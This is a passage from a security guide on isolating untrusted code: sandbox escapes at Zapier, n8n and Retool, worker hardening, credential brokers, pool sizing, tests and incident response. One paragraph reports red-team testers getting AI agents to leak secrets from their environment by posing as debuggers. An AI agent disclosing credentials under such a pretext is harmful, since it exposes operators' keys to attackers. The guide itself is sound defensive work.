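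In March 2022 the security company Zenity found that everyone in a Zapier customer's account shared one instance of AWS Lambda, the service that runs customers' code for Zapier. Zenity's *Zapescape organization wide control over Code by Zapier* explains that any user could take over the instance and read colleagues' code, data and secrets. They could do this from a private folder that administrators couldn't see. Other companies' accounts had separate instances, so the attack couldn't reach them. Zapier paid $900 and fixed the problem in August by giving each user their own instance.

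Cohen and Fogel cite this as a case where the isolation held and only the sharing was wrong, and they conclude that architectural isolation works. That is a fair reading of what happened in 2022, but a second case, made public four months before the date of their paper, complicates it.

Token Security's *Zapocalypse* (2026) describes how Zapier ran each user's Python inside a process that had just held cloud credentials. Zapier first deleted the credentials from the environment variables, but copies remained in the process's memory, where the user's code could find them. The credentials belonged to a role that could download software images from 1,111 private repositories. A comment in the code wrongly described the role as having no permissions, and gave this as the reason the deletion wasn't a security measure.

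One image contained a token for publishing Zapier's software packages, including one that loads in every signed-in user's browser. An attacker could have used it to act as any of those users, a far wider reach than in 2022. The researchers stopped after finding the token and published nothing. They reported the chain two days after starting work, and Zapier withdrew the token within four days and paid its maximum reward of $3,000.

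Lambda's isolation held in both cases. In 2022, people with different rights shared a worker. In 2026, the worker contained a secret whose permissions were wider than its name suggested. Token Security recommends running user code in a process that never receives the credentials, because deleting them from a process that already has them is unreliable.

### How these failures compare with in-process escapes

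Published escape-type flaws have been less frequent in the outer boundaries than in vm2. The five engines had seven in two years, while vm2 alone had about 18 flaws in the boundary between its realms in 2026. The comparison is inexact because some of the 18 fell short of a full escape, and the engine count leaves out kernel flaws such as Yibelo's. Most of the kernel's 3,500 flaws can't let code escape from a guest to its host, but nobody has published a count of those that can.

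Escapes also seem harder to find, though by less than one might hope. Cohen and Fogel estimated that a language model could help to test every gap in n8n's filter within hours. Yibelo's team also used a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reasoning and found the starting point for its attack within three days, but turning that into full control of a host took longer and required specialist knowledge. Vercel's challenge produced only one critical finding despite the large rewards, which is better evidence of difficulty than the size of any single payment. Zapier's much smaller rewards mostly reflect its own limits.

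An escape from an outer boundary can expose more than an escape from an in-process sandbox. Escaping vm2 usually exposes one application's keys, but escaping a microVM on a shared host could expose every customer on that host. A company that runs microVMs on its own server avoids this risk because no other company's sandboxes run there. It can further limit what an escape exposes by keeping its keys and database on a different machine.

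An in-process sandbox is still not a good substitute. One flaw in vm2 is enough for an attacker to reach the keys, whereas an attacker in a microVM that holds no keys needs a flaw in the host's code and then has to find something valuable on the host. The October failures are a good reason to put one boundary inside another, such as an isolate inside a microVM, and to update both.

### Choosing by code, tenants and delay

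In the table below, a tenant is a customer whose data must stay separate from other customers' data. As in the earlier inventory, the first column names the least trusted person who can influence the code. Each entry in the last column is a minimum and assumes the worker holds no keys. gVisor can replace a microVM where the server doesn't support virtualisation.

| Who can influence the code | Tenants | Delay allowed | Minimum boundary |
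|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own engineers, who review each other's work | One | Under 1 ms | An in-process sandbox, to catch accidents |
| Anyone, but only through arithmetic | Any number | Under 1 ms | A maintained evaluator that accepts and returns only numbers |
| A company's own staff, writing scripts or templates | One | Tens of ms | A restricted process under its own user account |
| Customers' administrators, writing short expressions | Several | A few ms | An isolate inside a restricted process that is already running and serves one tenant |
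| Strangers, through a model | One | Up to a second | gVisor or a microVM |
| Strangers, through a model | Several | Up to a second | A new microVM for each job |
| Strangers, through a model | Several | Tens of ms | MicroVMs started in advance, each used for one tenant and then discarded |
| Strangers, where the team can't maintain its own hosts | Several | A second or more | A hosted service with a separate sandbox for each tenant |

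## Building, testing and maintaining a separate worker

Unless the team keeps keys and other customers' data out of a container or microVM, it won't protect the application, as Zapier found in 2026. This section again uses the support desk's report builder as its example.

### Eight steps in order

The order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. For instance, a read-only file system gives little protection if the worker's account can make it writable again.

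| Step | What the team sets up | Failure that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate account or machine | A user account that owns nothing else | Escaped code reads the application's files or memory |
| 2. Empty environment | Only named variables, none of them secret | Code prints keys that the worker inherited |
| 3. Read-only file system | One small temporary folder for writing | Code alters the worker's own program or fills the disk |
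| 4. No network by default | No route out, including for name lookups | Code sends data away or attacks internal services |
| 5. Limits | Maximum memory, processor share, time and output | One job starves the others or floods the application |
| 6. Plain data in and out | JSON with a fixed set of fields | A returned object runs code in the host process |
| 7. One tenant per worker | A worker that only ever sees one company's jobs | Code reads another company's data |
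| 8. Disposal | A new worker after each job or short session | Code leaves something behind for a later job |

One Docker command can cover most of the first five steps. This one adapts an example in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, with illustrative limits:

```sh
docker run --rm --interactive \
  --runtime=runsc \
  --user 65532:65532 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
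  --network none \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 256m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 32 \
  report-worker
```

`--runtime=runsc` selects gVisor, which the operator has to install first. The two settings on the sixth line remove administrative powers and stop programs in the container from regaining them. An image can't drop those powers by itself, as NVIDIA points out in *Sandbox Image Hardening*, so anyone who starts the same image without these options gets a much less secure worker.

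### Accounts, files and network

n8n's internal mode skips the first step by running users' scripts under n8n's own account. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes the mode as "insecure by design", and n8n has deprecated it from version 3.0.

A team without containers can use systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux servers, to run the worker under a separate account. Its `DynamicUser` setting creates a temporary account and, according to Debian's copy of the manual, makes nearly all of the file system read-only. `ProtectProc=invisible` hides other users' processes from the worker, but according to systemd's manual it has no effect on the root user, so it works only with a separate account.

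A well-separated worker may still need a secret. n8n's external runner uses a shared token to connect to the main application, and an attacker who read it might be able to pose as a runner. In *Harden task runners*, n8n suggests a Linux security rule that stops code in the container from reading any process's environment variables. n8n also offers an image without a shell or package manager, which leaves an attacker fewer tools.

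A read-only file system stops code from changing files, but not from reading them. If the team mounts its whole project folder in the worker, the code may be able to read passwords in a `.env` file or a cloud credentials file. The report builder needs only the tickets for one report, so the application should send those to the worker and mount nothing.

Cutting off the network also blocks the metadata address, a local address from which programs on many cloud servers can fetch credentials. Retool's *Untrusted code sandboxing* describes a useful model for workers that do need a connection. Its app-building agent connects through a proxy that blocks private and local addresses, including the metadata address. The proxy should also control name lookups, because code can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. Anthropic adds that a proxy which checks only the requested host name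 may let code reach a different host behind the same provider.

### Limits, returned data and tenants

The host has to enforce the time limit, because code in the worker could switch off its own timer. The host also has to stop the container directly, because killing the command that launched a Docker container can leave the container running. Limits should be based on measurements of real jobs. Anthropic estimates that gVisor barely slows pure calculation but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower.

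Limiting output means limiting how much the host reads. A check on the length of the finished result comes too late if the result has already filled the host's memory:

```python
raw = worker.stdout.read(MAX_OUTPUT + 1)   # at most one byte past the limit
if len(raw) > MAX_OUTPUT:
    raise ValueError("output too long")

reply = json.loads(raw)
if not isinstance(reply, dict) or not isinstance(reply.get("text"), str):
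    raise ValueError("unexpected reply")
report = reply["text"]
```

Error messages from the worker need the same limit, because the code can write to that channel as well.

vm2's maintainers warn that when an application handles an object returned from their sandbox, even to log it, the object can run more code and evade the timeout. They advise developers to discard anything that isn't a simple value. JSON can't carry such an object, so an application that receives JSON from a separate worker can check the reply's type, which is much easier than handling a returned object safely. The text inside the reply is still untrusted.

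Sharing a worker between tenants undoes part of the isolation. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494*, published in February 2026, describes another escape from n8n's Python node. With external runners, the escape did not give an attacker access to the main application, but it might have exposed other tasks on the same runner. By default, n8n shuts down a runner after 15 idle seconds, so one that stays busy may serve many users. Sharing a runner is acceptable in a company whose workflow authors are allowed to see each other's data, but not on a platform with several customers.

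How soon to discard a worker depends on who uses it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* accepts either a new sandbox for each task or a rebuild on a schedule, such as weekly. A weekly rebuild suits one programmer's own machine, but the report builder should discard its worker after each report, because a single malicious ticket could otherwise affect every later report. If the worker runs under one of systemd's temporary accounts, the team must also delete leftover files, because a later service may receive the same account number and be able to access them.

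### Why credentials belong in another process

An application that stores its customers' passwords for other services must be able to decrypt them. Encryption protects the passwords if someone steals a copy of the database, but not if an attacker can run code in the process that holds the key. That is why one escape from n8n's sandbox exposed every stored credential.

Retool had the same weakness. Self-hosted installations without a separate container for running code ran some users' code in a sandbox on the backend server. Retool's *Code Executor Sandbox Escape*, which Cohen and Fogel date to July 2025, explains that someone who escaped the sandbox could run any code on that server and obtain the encryption key. The attacker needed a login and permission to edit workflows or create resources. People who build internal tools ordinarily have these permissions, which don't normally let them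 read all the company's passwords.

From version 3.251.0, Retool turned off backend code execution by default, so workflows and one type of authentication stopped working until the operator added the separate container. Flowise instead fell back to vm2 without warning operators.

Retool now runs the code inside the new container with NsJail, a tool that restricts Linux processes. But the container runs in privileged mode by default, which gives it access to the host machine's devices and, according to Retool, much more access than NsJail needs. Code that escaped NsJail could then attack the host. Retool recommends a narrower mode, which requires a recent version of Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers.

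n8n has separated only part of its code from the key, because expressions still run in the host process even in external mode. Cohen and Fogel recommend putting expression evaluation and credential management in separate processes with a narrow, authenticated connection between them.

A worker without network access can still leak a key through its output. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's red team, describes agents that had secrets in their environment variables and no open route to the internet. The testers pretended to be debugging a fault and got the agents to reveal several secrets in their chat replies. A report builder has a similar channel in the report itself, so the only reliable protection is to keep the key out of the worker.

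### A broker for approved calls

Some jobs need a service that requires a key. Suppose a report has to add up refunds in several currencies, using a paid exchange-rate service. A broker, meaning a separate process that holds the key and makes approved calls for the worker, can handle this:

1. The application starts a worker for one company and gives it a random token that expires when the job ends.
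2. The worker asks the broker for an exchange rate, naming two currencies.
3. The broker identifies the company from the token, checks that this job may request exchange rates, and checks both currency codes against a list.
4. The broker adds the key and calls the service at a fixed address.
5. It returns one number to the worker.

The worker can reach the broker through a local socket, a connection point that looks like a file, so the worker still needs no network access. The broker should take the company's identity from the token and never from the request, which hostile code may have written.

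A more general design forwards web requests through a proxy on the host. *Manage credentials* describes how Docker's sandboxes do this. The sandbox holds only a placeholder for the key, and the proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to a matching service. Existing programs then need few changes. However, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the key, and it may allow any request to that service, including ones the job doesn't need.

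An attacker who can't steal a key may still be able to use it through the broker. Hostile code in one company's worker can request every company's tickets if the broker accepts any database query, and can write to all the customers if it accepts any email. Defaults can also widen access unnoticed. Docker's stored service secrets are available to all future sandboxes unless the operator limits them to one, according to *Authenticate command-line tools*. In the proxy described by *Credentials & Connections*, from the access-control company Permit.io, a wildcard in a host name also matches across dots, so a pattern meant for one level of subdomains may include deeper ones that someone else controls.

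The broker should also return only the fields that the job needs. Some services repeat the request's headers in an error message or a test page, so a broker that passes on the whole response could expose the key to the worker. For the support desk, a few fixed operations are safer and easier to review than a general proxy. A coding agent that uses many services will probably need the proxy, with short-lived keys that permit as little as possible.

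### How many workers?

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The support desk renders 20 templates a second, and each takes 50 milliseconds:

average number of busy workers = 20 per second × 0.05 seconds = 1

One worker would have no spare capacity, so a queue would form as soon as a few requests arrived together and would not reliably clear. At a peak of 100 renders a second, five workers are busy on average. The table shows how larger pools perform at that peak, calculated with the Erlang C queueing formula. The table assumes that requests arrive at random, render times vary around 50 milliseconds, and each worker uses 100 MB.

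| Workers | Renders that have to wait | Average wait for those | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 50 ms | 600 MB |
| 8 | 17% | 17 ms | 800 MB |
| 10 | 4% | 10 ms | 1 GB |

Ten workers are a sensible choice here, and the server needs at least five processor cores for them at the peak.

Disposing of each worker after one render requires a larger pool. If a replacement takes 450 milliseconds to start, every render occupies a place in the pool for half a second. The average number of occupied places at the peak rises from five to 50, and keeping the share of renders that wait near 4% takes about 65 places and 6.5 GB of memory. Processor time may cost more than memory, because 100 starts a second at 450 milliseconds each could occupy 45 cores. A fast microVM gives only limited help, because the guest's kernel and Python need time and memory in addition to Firecracker's own memory overhead,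 which Anthropic puts at under 5 MiB.

The support desk can reuse a template worker within one company for a few minutes, since that company's administrators can already see its tickets. Forty active companies would then need at least 40 workers, or 4 GB, even if they render few templates. Reports are much rarer, so the support desk can start a new worker for each one.

The time limit also determines how easily one customer can block the others. With a two-second limit, a customer who submits five endless templates a second keeps ten workers busy. The application should therefore limit how many workers each customer can use at once, for instance to three.

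### Five harmless tests

The worker's outer boundary has to hold after any in-process sandbox has failed, so the tests should run as ordinary Python in the worker with that sandbox switched off. Otherwise a pass may only mean that the in-process sandbox blocked the test.

| Test | What the job does | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy secret | Returns its environment variables and the contents of every file it can read | A made-up key, planted in the host's environment and settings files, doesn't appear |
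| Blocked connection | Tries to reach a test server that the team runs, by name and by number | The server and its name service record nothing |
| Endless loop | Repeats an empty step for ever | The host stops it on time, no process remains, and the next job works |
| Oversized output | Prints more than the limit | The host stops reading, and its memory use stays level |
| Imitation template | Returns the text `{{ 3 + 4 }}` | The finished page or email shows those characters and not 7 |

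Each test needs a counterpart that should succeed. If the host can't reach the test server either, the blocked connection proves nothing. Here `run_in_worker` stands for the team's own function for submitting a job:

```python
import socket

def can_connect(host, port):
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=2).close()
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

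assert can_connect(TEST_HOST, 443)                         # from the host
assert not run_in_worker(can_connect, TEST_HOST, 443)      # from the worker
```

The team can also use dummy secrets to test whether tenants are kept separate. It puts one made-up key in company A's tickets and another in company B's, then checks that neither company's jobs can find the other's key. The test with the imitation template has to continue to the customer's screen, because a second evaluation like the one in n8n's forms happens after the worker has finished.

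At least one test should go through the product's normal interface and record which machine ran the code. Two n8n users reported that the internal runner still started after they had selected external mode, one in version 1.120.4 (*External task runners*) and the other in 2.0.3 (*Internal "JS Task Runner" spawns despite N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external*). In the earlier report, that runner also ran the users' code. Something in the users' own set-ups may have contributed, but a test that only read the setting would have passed in both cases.

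The team should repeat the tests after every upgrade. Another user's post, *PSA*, reports that a Node upgrade in n8n 2.8.0 made external runners crash on startup, so every Code node failed. The failure was safe, but it pressures operators to return to internal mode until a fix arrives. It's better to find such a problem on a test server. The worker's image contains its own copies of Python, Jinja2 and other libraries, which upgrading the main application may not update. n8n requires the runner image to match the main image's version, so its operators have to upgrade both.

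### When someone publishes a new escape

The first step in the response is to find every copy of the affected library. `npm ls vm2` lists the packages that bring vm2 into a Node project, and `pip show jinja2` lists the installed Python packages that require Jinja2. The search has to cover worker images as well as the main application. It can still miss copied code and forks, such as the version of vm2 inside Flowise, so the evaluator inventory is still useful.

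Next, the team checks whether its own versions are affected. Published ranges can be incomplete, and the advisory for CVE-2026-26956 at first named too few versions of Node. Maintainers often add a test when they fix an escape, and the team can run that test against its exact combination of versions in a disposable worker with no network or secrets. If the escape works, those versions are affected. The team should install the fix even if the escape fails, because some unimportant difference may have caused the failure.

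Exposure to a flaw can depend on settings as well as software version. Lutra Security records CVE-2026-86083 as a flaw only in n8n's old expression engine, so two companies running the same release could have differed in their exposure.

If no fix is available, or testing would take days, the team should switch off the feature. For the February flaw in its Python node, n8n advised administrators to remove the Code node by adding `n8n-nodes-base.code` to the `NODES_EXCLUDE` setting, or to let only fully trusted people edit workflows. It described both as incomplete, short-term measures. Removing the Code node also doesn't protect against flaws in expressions. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* describes a flaw in the old expression engine that let workflow authors run code as the n8n process, and only upgrading or switching engines would have dealt with it.

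The team also has to find out whether anyone used the escape before the fix. Template renderers and expression evaluators rarely have a reason to start another program, so a shell or download tool among their child processes is strong evidence of an attack. Features that launch a browser do start other programs, so the team first needs a list of the expected ones. Finding no suspicious processes doesn't rule out an attack, because code inside n8n's host process could read the key and query the database without starting another program. Reviewers should also look at outgoing connections and recent changes to workflows. Evidence on a disposable worker is lost when the worker is deleted, so the host has to keep its own log of started programs, refused connections and jobs that ran out of time.

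Cohen and Fogel advise rotating all stored credentials, meaning replacing them, on any platform that ran a version with a known escape. That is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of connections, and most such companies were probably never attacked. But an attacker can copy a key without leaving a trace, so it's hard to justify an exception for a server that strangers or many customers could reach. The order of the work matters:

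1. Install the fix or switch off the feature, so that an attacker can't read the new credentials too.
2. Check the stored address of every service. Cohen and Fogel's altered address would have sent the new key straight to their server.
3. Replace the application's encryption key and the keys that sign logins.
4. Issue new credentials at each outside service and revoke the old ones. Encrypting the old ones again doesn't help, because the attacker may already have them in readable form.

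If the escape happened in a worker that held no keys, the team can usually skip the last two steps. It still has to work out which company's data the job contained, and it can find the calls the worker made before its token expired in the broker's log.
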